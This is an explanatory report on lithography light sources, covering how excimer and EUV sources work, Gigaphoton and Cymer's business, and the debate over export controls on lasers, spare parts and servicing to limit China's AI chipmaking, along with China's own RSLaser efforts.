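# Gigaphoton, lithography light sources and China's effort to replace them

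## How lithography light sources work and who makes them

The light source in a lithography machine, or scanner, produces the light that the machine uses to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. In deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the chip industry's main method, the source is an excimer laser, a pulsed gas laser that emits ultraviolet light. Two firms supply nearly all of these lasers. Cymer, based in San Diego, belongs to the Dutch scanner maker ASML, and Gigaphoton, based in Japan, is a subsidiary of the construction-machinery maker Komatsu. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest layers of the most advanced chips, needs a different kind of source, and only ASML sells EUV scanners.

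These lasers have become a topic in AI policy because of compute governance, the idea of steering AI development by controlling access to the chips it runs on and to the means of making them. Analysts in that field look for chokepoints, which are inputs that advanced chip production needs and that only a few firms in the United States and allied countries supply. Light sources are a plausible candidate because a scanner can't work without one and few companies have built one good enough for factory use.

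### Wavelength and feature size

In a DUV scanner, light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a lens projects a reduced image of it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The scanner exposes one small field, moves to the next and carries on across the wafer. Diffraction limits how fine the image can be, and the usual formula for the limit is

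R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern. λ is the wavelength, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

Immersion DUV, the most advanced form of DUV, uses 193 nm light and puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k1 at 0.266, R is 0.266 × 193 / 1.35, or 38 nm, the resolution that both ASML and its Japanese rival Nikon quote for such scanners. Chipmakers can print finer features with the same machines by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures. Each extra exposure takes more scanner time and laser pulses. EUV uses 13.5 nm light. At an NA of 0.33 and the same k1, the formula gives about 11 nm in one exposure.

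### Inside an argon fluoride laser

The 193 nm light comes from argon fluoride (ArF), a molecule that does not ordinarily form because argon is a noble gas. The laser chamber holds pressurised gas, mostly neon, with a few per cent of argon and a trace of fluorine. A high-voltage discharge between two long electrodes turns the gas into a plasma for some tens of nanoseconds. Electrons in the discharge energise the argon and break up the fluorine, and the two combine into an excited ArF molecule. Within nanoseconds the molecule emits an ultraviolet photon and drops to a state in which almost nothing holds its atoms together, so it falls apart.

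That last step makes the gas work so well as a laser. A laser amplifies light only while more molecules are in the upper energy state than the lower one, and in this gas the lower state empties almost at once. *The Enduring Impact of Excimer Lasers* (Jeff Hecht, Optics & Photonics News, 2026) traces the discovery to several American laboratories in 1975. Their first machines used electron beams to excite the gas, and one laboratory had to knock down an outside wall to get its beam generator in. Electric discharges proved far more practical. Older DUV scanners use a similar laser with krypton fluoride (KrF), which emits at 248 nm.

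Photons passing back and forth between mirrors trigger the emission of more photons like them, and a pulse of light leaves the chamber. At 6,000 pulses a second, the discharges are 167 microseconds apart, and a fan has to blow the spent gas out from between the electrodes before the next one. The discharges also send sound waves through the chamber, which can disturb later pulses. Wakana explains that Gigaphoton redesigned the chamber of its newest laser to improve the gas flow and damp these waves.

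A raw ArF pulse spreads over a band hundreds of picometres wide. This is too broad for lithography, because a lens bends each wavelength by a slightly different amount and the image would blur. A line-narrowing module, built around prisms and a diffraction grating, sends only a thin slice of the band back into the chamber for amplification, which wastes most of the light. One chamber is enough for the KrF lasers of older chip generations, but ArF sources have used two since roughly the 90 nm generation. The first chamber makes a weak pulse with a very narrow spectrum. The second fires just as that pulse arrives and amplifies it, keeping its wavelength. Cymer's later designs send the pulse around a ring through the amplifier. Gigaphoton gives the second chamber its own mirrors, making it in effect a second laser, with its wavelength set by the incoming pulse. The company sells this arrangement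 under the name Injection Lock.

Buyers compare these lasers on several measures, including average power, repetition rate and pulse energy. Average power is the light energy delivered per second, and it limits how quickly the scanner can expose a wafer. Repetition rate is the number of pulses per second. Dividing power by repetition rate gives the energy of one pulse. Gigaphoton's GT64A, introduced in 2013 and described in the company's *State of the Art ArF Immersion Excimer Laser*, reaches 120 W at 6,000 pulses a second, or 20 mJ a pulse. The current model, the GT80A, began shipping in 2024 and reaches 90 W at 6,750 pulses a second, or about 13 mJ a pulse, according to Gigaphoton's *GT80A*. The lower maximum power is not a step backwards, because Gigaphoton had specified 120 W with 450 mm wafers in mind and the industry stayed with 300 mm.

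Linewidth is the width of the band of wavelengths in the beam. Suppliers usually state it as E95, the width that holds 95% of the energy. The GT80A has an E95 linewidth of 300 femtometres (0.3 pm), about one part in 640,000 of the wavelength. The table adds two other models, with figures from Thomasnet's *ArF Light Source targets immersion lithography tools* (2006) and Gigaphoton's *An Immersion Lithography Light Source That Meets More Stringent Technological Demands*.

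| Gigaphoton model | Power | Pulses per second | Linewidth (E95) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GT61A (2006) | 60 W | 6,000 | 0.35 pm |
| GT64A (2013) | 60–120 W | 6,000 | 0.25 pm |
| GT66A | 60–90 W | 6,000 | 0.300 ± 0.0015 pm |
| GT80A (2024) | 60–90 W | 6,750 | 0.300 ± 0.0015 pm |

Power and repetition rate have changed little in eighteen years, and much of the progress has been in tightening the tolerance on the linewidth (E95). A change in E95 changes the width of the printed lines roughly in proportion, so chipmakers care more about keeping it the same on every wafer than about making it as narrow as possible. The central wavelength must also stay stable to within about 0.030 pm for chips of the 45 to 28 nm generations, and 0.012 pm at 7 nm. A competing laser could therefore match the power of these lasers and still be some way from a usable product.

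Dose stability is the hardest of the numbers to find in public, and Gigaphoton's specification for the GT80A doesn't include it. The dose is the total light energy that lands on a given spot of the wafer. Each spot receives several dozen pulses as the scanner's slit of light passes over it, so errors in single pulses partly cancel. If pulses vary at random by 3%, the total from 50 pulses varies by 3% / √50, or about 0.4%. The control system reduces this further by adjusting each pulse to make up for the ones before it. Averaging over more pulses also smooths speckle, a grainy interference pattern in laser light that roughens the edges of printed lines. Gigaphoton says the GT80A's faster pulsing and a new optical module reduce speckle contrast by 36% compared with its GT65 generation.

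### What wears out

An excimer laser wears out its own parts as it runs. Each discharge erodes a little metal from the electrodes. Fluorine, one of the most reactive elements, attacks the chamber walls and forms impurities that weaken later pulses, so the laser has to replace part of its gas while running. The ultraviolet light slowly damages the windows, prisms and mirrors in its path. Faster pulsing makes this damage worse because it heats the optics more, a problem Wakana's team had to solve for the GT80A.

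Neon makes up most of the gas bill. Gigaphoton's GT63A used about 200,000 litres a year until a new gas-control system halved that. By 2018, both suppliers had recycling systems with stated savings of around 90%.

Chambers have become much more durable. According to Thomasnet's 2006 announcement of Gigaphoton's GT61A, its two chambers had replacement intervals of 20 and 30 billion pulses, and its mirrors 12 billion. Gigaphoton's maximum chamber life reached 40 billion pulses on the GT64A in 2015, 60 billion in 2018, and 100 billion on a version of the GT66A in 2020. Cymer's reached 90 billion in 2015 and 120 billion in 2018, with 180 billion expected from the next model. These are maximum lifetimes, and a typical chamber may well fall short of them.

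At 6,000 pulses a second, a laser fires a billion pulses in 46 hours, so a chamber that lasts 100 billion pulses would run for about 4,600 hours, or 193 days of continuous firing. Lasers in a factory pause while the scanner moves between fields and changes wafers. A laser that fires half the time would need a new chamber after about thirteen months. On the same assumption, the 2006 chambers would have lasted between eleven and seventeen weeks.

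A worn part stops the scanner as well as the laser, and Tsushima, writing about the GT66A, ties laser downtime closely to the lifetime of consumable parts. This has shaped Gigaphoton's business model, which its head of corporate planning, Takaku (高久) (2025), describes in *サステナブルなギガフォトンのビジネスモデル* ("Gigaphoton's sustainable business model"). Scanner makers buy the laser, and chipmakers then pay Gigaphoton by the pulse under a contract that covers replacement parts and guarantees a level of uptime. Gigaphoton takes back worn modules, refurbishes them and sends them out again as spares. The chipmaker therefore depends on Gigaphoton for as long as the laser runs, which is why the argument over export controls covers spare parts as well as complete machines.

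### Gigaphoton and Cymer

Komatsu's work on excimer lasers grew out of a laser system for diagnosing engine combustion, which it launched in 1984, according to Gigaphoton's timeline. It marketed Japan's first excimer laser in 1985 and, in 1987, what Gigaphoton (2011) calls the world's first for semiconductor lithography. In August 2000, Komatsu and Ushio, a Japanese maker of lamps and light sources, set up Gigaphoton as an equal joint venture. Komatsu supplied the laser technology and factories, and Ushio provided the sales and service network. Gigaphoton announced in 2011 that Komatsu had agreed to buy Ushio's half, and Komatsu is still the sole owner. According to Takaku, the company had about 1,400 employees in March 2025 and had shipped 2,500 light sources.

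Cymer was the larger firm for most of this period. When ASML (2012) announced that it would buy the company for €1.95 billion, Cymer had about 3,750 light sources installed worldwide. ASML wanted Cymer mainly for its work on the light source for ASML's EUV scanners, which was badly behind. Machines at customers' sites ran on at most 11 W and exposed up to seven wafers an hour, against a target of 105 W and 69 wafers. The purchase, which ASML (2013) completed on 30 May 2013, provided money to fix this. It also gave the dominant scanner maker ownership of one of the two DUV laser suppliers. ASML promised that its scanners would continue to work with light sources from every manufacturer, and that customers could choose. Gigaphoton still lists ASML among its buyers, along with Nikon and Canon.

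Recent market shares are hard to establish. The best independent figures come from the Korean competition authority's review of the merger between ASML and Cymer. *ASML-Cymer merger imminent after Korean approval* (2013) reports that the authority put Cymer's share of DUV lithography sources in 2011 at 72% and Gigaphoton's at 28%. This fits reasonably well with the shipment numbers, since Gigaphoton had shipped 1,000 lasers by late 2011, which would be 21% of the two firms' total if Cymer's figure is 3,750.

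Gigaphoton's own figures are much more favourable. Tochigi Prefecture's profile *Gigaphoton Inc*, based on an interview at the company, says its share rose from a few per cent in 2000 to almost half in 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the Korean figure unless the two count different things. The company's timeline gives 65% for 2015. A year or two later, its chief executive said in an interview published by Gigaphoton that its share had passed 50% worldwide, and in 2018 the company announced a 70% share in China. Some of these claims may be true as measures of sales, since a firm can win more than half of a year's new orders while most of the lasers in factories are still its rival's. No neutral count from the 2020s appears to be public. Gigaphoton seems to have gained considerable share since 2011, and both firms still seem to have a substantial part of the market.

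Takaku describes the two as the world's only makers of lithography excimer lasers, but Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, also builds them. In the same presentation, Gigaphoton puts the market for lithography light sources at $0.35 billion, compared with $10 billion for scanners and $600 billion for chips.

### The EUV source

Commercial EUV scanners use light at 13.5 nm, which no excimer laser emits, so they get it from laser-produced plasma. *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source* (Mizoguchi, 2025) describes ASML's 250 W design. A heated crucible pushes molten tin through a tiny nozzle, and vibration breaks the jet into droplets about 20 micrometres across, which fly through a vacuum chamber at 80 to 100 metres a second. Fifty thousand times a second, a weak laser pulse prepares a droplet, and a much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser then heats it to around 300,000 kelvin,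 producing a plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light.

The strong pulse comes from the drive laser, made by the German company Trumpf. It amplifies small pulses through four carbon dioxide lasers in a row, each of the 10 kW class and derived from welding machines. Conversion efficiency is the share of the drive laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light at the plasma. Photonics Online's *ASML Honors TRUMPF For New EUV Laser* (2025) describes a successor to this laser, with series production from 2026, and an exclusive partnership between Trumpf and ASML.

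EUV light leaves the plasma in all directions, and a curved mirror 66 cm across, called the collector, gathers part of it. The collector, made by the German optics company Zeiss, is shaped like half an egg, so light from the plasma at one focus converges on a second, called the intermediate focus. There the light passes from the source into the scanner, and the power quoted for a commercial source is normally the power at this point. Each mirror in the scanner reflects about 68% of the light, so a path with eleven mirrors delivers about 1.4% of the light that enters it.

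Tin also ends up on the collector mirror, despite a flow of hydrogen that etches it away. Mizoguchi reports that the collector lost 0.6% of its reflectivity per billion pulses in 2015 and 0.1% in 2020. At 50,000 pulses a second, a billion pulses take less than six hours, so even at the 2020 rate the mirror would lose a tenth of its reflectivity in about 23 days of continuous firing. Replacing a collector once took 50 hours and now takes about seven.

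EUV sources began running stably at 250 W in 2018, and chipmakers then started using EUV in volume production. In 2024 Hummler, ASML's lead engineer for the NXE:3800E scanner's source, presented it as a 500 W-class design. TechSpot gives 600 W and about 220 wafers an hour for the latest production models. In February 2026 ASML announced that it had reached 1,000 W by doubling the droplet rate and adding a second shaping pulse before the main one. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) describes the result as a demonstration, not yet a product. Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for EUV sources, said the system could hold that power under customers' operating requirements, and Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) puts the expected output at about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. Electricity may become the limiting factor.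 Mizoguchi notes that the drive laser already draws more than a megawatt, which restricts where a factory can be built.

Gigaphoton also tried to build a source of this kind and made considerable progress, though it has none on the market. Komatsu's researchers worked in a Japanese national project that began in 2001. They combined tin droplets, a preparatory pulse and a carbon dioxide laser, the method the industry now uses, and reached 50 W, a world record at the time. Mizoguchi, a former Gigaphoton executive, insists that the method is a Japanese invention. Gigaphoton took over the work in 2012 and, with government money, eventually showed 330 W.

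That was a peak figure. *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022), a paper from the company, reports data near 300 W from short runs and collector wear measured at around 125 W. It is impossible to know whether Gigaphoton could have closed that gap, because it lost its customers first. ASML had bought Cymer and no longer needed an outside supplier, and Nikon and Canon had given up on EUV scanners. Gigaphoton withdrew, closed its development site at Hiratsuka in 2022 and gave the drive laser to Kyushu University. It has since turned the technology into a smaller source for inspecting EUV masks, and Gigaphoton (2026) announced new results on that source for a conference in September. ASML has no second supplier of light sources for printing chips with EUV, and no competitor in EUV scanners.

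## The case for controlling light sources

The case for treating light sources as a chokepoint rests on AI developers' need for large numbers of advanced chips. Chipmakers can't print those chips without scanners, and the scanners depend on light sources from a few firms in allied countries. Governments that could stop those firms selling to China would have some control over how many AI chips China can produce. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes this kind of case for controlling chipmaking equipment in general. Its *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* credits such controls with setting back China's AI chipmaking and underpinning the American lead in AI infrastructure.

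Few analysts extend the argument for controls to light sources, and those who do have had two aims. In 2021 the aim was to keep light sources from Chinese companies trying to build their own scanners. More recent proposals would cut off the parts and servicing that keep foreign scanners running in Chinese factories.

### What CSET recommended

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, set out much of the argument in early 2021. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) called advanced photolithography equipment China's "top chokepoint", meaning EUV scanners first and argon fluoride immersion scanners second. Scanners are the most expensive tools in a chip factory, and no other tool combines such fine resolution with the speed needed for mass production. Only ASML and Nikon sold immersion scanners, so China had no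 share of that market. The report's lithography chapter covers complete machines and does not mention Cymer or Gigaphoton.

In the companion policy brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) recommended that the Netherlands and Japan control scanners. He also recommended that the United States and Germany control the inputs to EUV scanners, "such as light sources, mirrors, and laser amplifiers", to make it harder for Chinese firms to build EUV scanners themselves. These two countries match the suppliers, since Cymer is American and Zeiss and Trumpf are German. Japan would control immersion scanners and the machines that coat and develop the light-sensitive layer on the wafer. An appendix lists each chokepoint with the smallest group of countries that could control it, but has no entry for light sources.

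In an endnote, Khan writes that Cymer makes a light source for ASML's machines and that Gigaphoton "also develops advanced light sources". Khan adds that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member agreement on export controls, already lists "specially designed components" of EUV tools, and asks the United States and the other members to read those words as covering EUV light sources. Japan is a member, so this request applies to it, though the main text does not ask this of Japan. The request had practical relevance in January 2021 because Gigaphoton had not yet closed its EUV development site. Neither the endnote nor the passage in the main text concerns excimer lasers.

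CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (March 2021) recommends that the United States and its allies control specialised light sources for argon fluoride immersion tools as well as for EUV. Chinese firms were already trying to make such components, and CSET wanted to stop them from using imports to skip years of expensive work. This is CSET's clearest recommendation to control the kind of laser that Gigaphoton sells.

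The claim that two firms make all the world's lithography lasers comes from Gigaphoton. CSET does not make it in any of these recommendations. Khan names Cymer and Gigaphoton in an endnote but does not call them the only suppliers. The China Project's *Beijing wants its own EUV light source* also names both, Cymer for EUV and Gigaphoton for DUV.

To identify robust chokepoints, Khan looks for items that are hard to copy, expensive, dependent on know-how that is difficult to pass on, and made by few suppliers. Excimer lasers meet most of these conditions, but their $0.35 billion market is tiny beside China's semiconductor subsidies, which Khan estimates at $15 billion a year. Cost alone would not keep China out, so any lasting chokepoint has to depend on the difficulty of the engineering.

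CSET returned to the subject in July 2025, when its researchers found that China had made little progress in lithography over five years (Fang, 2025, *China Faces Critical Chokepoint in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*). CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says* quotes two of them, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, as saying that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint". They based this on market-share data, which is good evidence about finished scanners but much weaker evidence about components, because a Chinese company could have a working laser for years before anyone sold a scanner that used it.

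### Why attention moved to parts and servicing

By 2025 China had bought a large fleet of foreign scanners. McGuire (2025) testified to a House subcommittee, in *Protecting the Foundation*, that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations.

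*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), estimates that those 90 machines could process "several million" wafers a year. A scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour could in theory make 2.4 million passes a year, each exposing one wafer once, so 90 scanners could make 216 million. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and with immersion scanners the dozen or so finest layers need two to four exposures each. At 100 passes per wafer, the 90 scanners could process about 2.2 million wafers a year. The paper's higher figure is possible if older scanners handle the less demanding layers.

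These figures are ceilings, since no factory runs its scanners without a break, but they are far above what Huawei needs. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and only a fifth of them work, that target takes about 133,000 wafers, or 6% of the ceiling. Memory and packaging also limit China's output of AI chips, but the number of scanners would not keep Huawei from reaching its target.

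A ban on new scanners would therefore come too late to prevent production on this scale, so attention has turned to stopping the existing ones. McGuire says allied toolmakers still keep staff at factories run by Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. He thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's servicing. Fedasiuk and Torres write that the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months.

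The House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party made a broader case in its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. By McGuire's account, the report found that five Chinese chipmakers under comprehensive American controls were among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker. The committee recommended two bans covering all of China. One would apply to all equipment that can process 300 mm wafers, the size advanced factories use, and the other to a list of tools that includes every DUV scanner.

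At the same hearing as McGuire, Ball (2025) argued for component controls in *Export Control Loopholes*. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that Chinese companies can buy specialised parts and rebuild advanced machines themselves. He added that American and allied firms may sell China even some parts of EUV scanners. Neither he nor McGuire singled out light sources. Fedasiuk and Torres want component controls too, but only in later legislation, because assembling a scanner from separate parts is much harder than buying a complete one.

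### What the rules cover

McGuire's testimony describes the rules as they stood in November 2025. The United States bars the export to China of certain tools for making advanced chips, along with sophisticated components "specially designed" for them, wherever in the country they are going. It blocks all American tools from reaching China's advanced factories and forbids Americans to service equipment there. American firms also cannot sell components to most Chinese toolmakers, because the government has put those toolmakers on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods.

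The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of similar lists of tools to all of China, but both still allow sales of some DUV scanners. For example, according to Ball, the Dutch government lets certain Chinese firms buy ASML's NXT:1980i to make older kinds of chip. Neither country restricts components unless they are specially designed for a tool on its China-wide list, and servicing is largely unrestricted. The table shows how these rules apply to light sources.

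| | American suppliers, such as Cymer | Dutch and Japanese suppliers, such as ASML and Gigaphoton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV sources | Restricted across China if specially designed for EUV scanners | Restricted on the same condition |
| Excimer lasers and spare parts | Restricted across China if specially designed for a controlled scanner; no sales to most Chinese toolmakers | Restricted only if specially designed for a controlled scanner |
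| Servicing | Forbidden at advanced factories | Largely unrestricted |

A complete EUV source has no obvious use outside an EUV scanner, so it should count as specially designed. It is less clear whether its parts do. The amplifiers in Trumpf's drive laser, for example, derive from welding machines, and overlaps like this may explain why Ball found some EUV parts still on sale to China.

Gigaphoton can apparently still supply China with much of its product range. According to McGuire, Japanese law would not stop it from selling lasers and replacement chambers for scanners that Japan and the Netherlands leave uncontrolled, or from servicing them. It is less clear whether it could sell a laser that fits both a controlled scanner and an uncontrolled one, because that would depend on how Japanese officials interpret "specially designed". McGuire considers it a significant loophole that Japanese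 component makers can sell to Chinese toolmakers.

American law does not close this gap. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to foreign-made tools through the foreign direct product rule, which lets it regulate goods made abroad with American technology. The new version covers tools with any American content or any part, such as a chip, made with American technology, but it exempts 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Fedasiuk and Torres were still asking for limits on allied servicing in April 2026, so that gap had evidently not closed by then.

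### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan group of 15 members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, to bring allied rules into line with American ones. According to AEI's summary, the bill would ban selling or servicing chokepoint tools bound for China, including DUV immersion machines. It sets a timetable for talks with allies, after which the United States would have to impose stricter controls on its own. The servicing ban matters most for light sources, because lasers frequently need new modules. How far it would cover Gigaphoton's replacement chambers depends on the definitions in the final text.

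Allied governments have lobbied hard against the bill. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of European Union trade ministers on 30 November. Khan had wanted two countries, one of them Germany, to control the inputs to EUV scanners, and Zeiss has warned that the American measures could disrupt supply chains. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

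The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026. According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), the bill's supporters had tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress wanted to pass by year's end. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the proposal too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time. He still expected enough support in Congress for continued limits on advanced chip technology. The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to argue against the proposal.

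### Japan and the second supplier

The United States can restrict Cymer directly, but Gigaphoton falls under Japanese law. If Washington acted alone, Gigaphoton could take over Cymer's orders in China. Something similar has happened with other equipment. The Select Committee found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms could not supply. Their total revenue from China grew by only half. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that American restrictions push Chinese buyers towards suppliers in China and third countries.

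Cutting off Cymer's spare parts would be harder for China to work around than cutting off its new lasers. A Gigaphoton chamber presumably won't fit a Cymer laser, so a factory would have to replace the whole laser. But Gigaphoton claimed a 70% share of the Chinese market in 2018. If its share of the lasers now in use is close to that, the cutoff wouldn't affect most of China's scanners.

The United States could get around this problem by ending Japan's exemption from the foreign direct product rule. McGuire argues that foreign firms could hardly design around the rule, since every tool contains an advanced chip and nobody can make one without American technology. The same should be true of an excimer laser and its control electronics. Fedasiuk and Torres propose using the rule to give Washington a legal claim over ASML's scanners because they contain American subsystems such as Cymer's light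 sources. Cymer's lasers alone might not secure that claim, because ASML has promised customers a choice of light source and a Chinese chipmaker could ask for a Gigaphoton laser instead. McGuire's version avoids that weakness because it applies regardless of who made the laser.

Supporters of tighter controls disagree about when to use this power. Fedasiuk and Torres call it a last resort. Ball would turn to it if diplomacy fails in the near term. McGuire would suspend the exemptions now and restore them for each country that matches American rules. The United States used this approach in 2022 to build a coalition for export controls on Russia.

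*Preserving the Chokepoints*, an earlier CSET brief, is more cautious. It accepts that extraterritorial rules can work in the short run but warns that they encourage companies to remove American technology from their products, so it recommends a new multilateral agreement instead. McGuire has a good answer, which is that this would be hard to do because a company would have to remove American technology from the entire chip supply chain. But his proposal would still mean threatening the governments whose officials would have to help enforce the rules.

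Japan reportedly reached an informal agreement with the United States and the Netherlands in January 2023 to restrict some lithography tools, and later expanded its own controls. Khan had expected Japan to be easier to persuade than the Netherlands. But years of talks have not closed the gaps in controls on components and servicing. IO+ reports that the American plans could also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

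Japan also has to consider Chinese retaliation. In early 2021, Khan wrote that China had not substantially restricted its exports in response to American chip controls. But by late 2025, Ball was citing China's controls on refined rare earths and magnets as proof that it would use its exports as leverage.

### What a parts cut-off would do

If Japan and the United States acted together, they could probably stop many of China's scanners from working. Khan thought that imported machines might take years to fall into disrepair, and he called it speculative that China would fail to repair them. He expected faster results from controls on photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that factories constantly use up, which he compared to printer ink cartridges. An excimer laser is more like an ink cartridge than most of a scanner is, because its chambers wear out quickly.

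By a rough calculation, the effects could appear within months. Assume that lasers fire half the time, every chamber lasts 100 billion pulses (about thirteen months at that rate), the chambers in use are evenly spread in age, and no factory has spares. Half of the chambers would then wear out within six and a half months. Each laser needs both of its chambers, so if their ages are unrelated, half of the lasers would stop in a little under four months.

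Real factories would last longer than that. Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled foreign equipment, and one spare pair of chambers per laser would buy about another year. Factories could also take parts from idle machines or save the best lasers for the most valuable chips. Chinese-made replacements would weaken the effect further. Khan points out that a cut-off would also have to cover technical data, or foreign firms could keep offering repairs.

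The main objection to controls is that the same lasers also print ordinary chips. Ball notes that immersion scanners make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. McGuire cites estimates that China made 34% of the world's mature chips (28 nm and above) in 2023 and will make 47% by 2027. A sudden loss of much of that output would hurt car and appliance makers worldwide, as the pandemic chip shortages did.

McGuire wants to slow China's production of mature chips because he fears that other countries will come to depend on them. That is a reason to limit new factories over several years, but a much weaker argument for shutting down existing ones within months. Foreign companies such as TSMC and SK Hynix also run factories in China, and Khan suggested exempting them if they obeyed allied rules on chip sales.

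Governments could limit the cut-off to advanced factories, as the American servicing ban does, but it would be hard to stop other factories from passing on their spare parts. Khan saw little risk of this with complete tools, which fill rooms, break easily and usually need the supplier's help to install. A laser chamber is much easier to move. Gigaphoton's pay-per-pulse contracts might help, because the company should know roughly how many chambers each laser needs and notice if some go missing. This would only work at factories that Gigaphoton continued to serve.

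Suppliers would also lose money. Chinese customers provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and IO+ now puts their share at about a fifth. Khan estimated in 2021 that barring equipment sales to every factory in China would cost toolmakers $11.2 billion in gross margin over two years, or $6.3 billion if the ban covered only chips at 28 nm and below. He expected little long-term damage, because chipmakers would build new factories elsewhere to meet the same demand. That reasoning applies well to Gigaphoton, which is paid by the pulse and so earns money wherever the chips are made.

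Khan suggests using public research money partly to compensate firms for lost sales and to win over allies. For light sources, this would be fairly cheap. If China accounted for a third of the market, which Gigaphoton estimates at $0.35 billion, all suppliers combined would lose about $120 million in sales a year. The loss would be higher if Gigaphoton's estimate leaves out service income.

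## The light sources China has built

Cutting off foreign lasers and spare parts would be much less effective if Chinese firms could supply their own, and they plausibly could soon. Beijing RSLaser supplies China's main scanner maker, and one of RSLaser's lasers is reportedly in an immersion scanner that is close to finishing customer trials. In October 2026, a two-year-old company publicly showed a prototype EUV source. But most of the figures for Chinese light sources come from company specifications or second-hand press reports. Where they allow a comparison, Chinese excimer lasers trail commercial ones by a modest factor, and Chinese EUV sources trail by a very large one.

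### Beijing RSLaser

Chinese institutes have studied excimer lasers since the 1970s. Work on lasers for lithography sped up after 2009 with money from the 02 Special Project, a state programme for chipmaking equipment. RSLaser began in July 2016 with registered capital of 120 million yuan (about $19 million) and the backing of two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to China Daily's *China's first high power laser born in BDA* (2018). Huawei has since invested in RSLaser through its venture capital arm, Habo.

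The state programme also gave RSLaser a customer, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which designs scanners and assembles them from other companies' parts. Platonov and Zheng (2021) write in *Deep Dive* that the programme required Chinese suppliers to offer their most advanced products only to SMEE. By 2021 RSLaser was SMEE's main supplier of light sources.

In 2018 RSLaser described three product lines: a KrF laser, an ArF laser for dry scanners and an ArF laser for immersion scanners. Its prototype ArF laser fired 4,000 pulses a second and was meant for chips of the 90 and 65 nm generations. The company expected to develop the KrF laser quickly because the chamber and optics needed only minor changes. China Daily does not give that laser's power or repetition rate. The first high-power laser to pass RSLaser's factory tests went to a research institute of the Academy rather than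 a chip factory.

The clearest performance figures come from press reporting in 2021. Platonov and Zheng write that RSLaser had delivered a 40 W ArF laser running at 4,000 pulses a second, while ASML's NXT:1980Di, an immersion scanner, uses a 60 W laser at 6,000. Both work out at 10 mJ a pulse, so RSLaser had matched the pulse energy but not the pulse rate. Raising the rate to 6,000 is hard because it leaves a third less time to clear the spent gas between pulses. Gigaphoton announced a 60 W, 6,000-pulse-a-second laser in 2006, which puts RSLaser about fifteen years behind on power and pulse rate. The figures don't cover linewidth, dose stability or chamber life, where a new supplier could be much further behind.

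RSLaser's engineers know the remaining problems well. Jiang (2022), in *Key Technologies and Applications of Excimer Laser as Light Sources in Lithography*, reviewed the technology while affiliated with both the company and the Academy's Institute of Microelectronics. Jiang cites 65 works, which deal with the control of two-chamber lasers, shock waves in the gas, fluorine control, impurities, wavelength stability and damage to calcium fluoride windows. Only two are Chinese studies of excimer lasers, one a simulation of shock waves and the other a model of pulse energy. The list suggests that RSLaser has learned much of the technology from its competitors' papers and patents, although any review of a mature technology will naturally lean on the firms that developed it. Those papers and patents seldom explain how to make a chamber last for tens of billions of pulses.

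Chip factories probably use some RSLaser lasers. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that RSLaser has supplied light sources for SMEE's older DUV scanners. SMEE's 600 series, for 90 nm chips, has entered mass production, according to TrendForce's *Decoding China's Lithography Push to Challenge ASML* (2025). The number of lasers in use may be small, though, because most of SMEE's revenue from chipmaking scanners in 2021 came from i-line machines, an older type that uses a mercury lamp instead of a laser.

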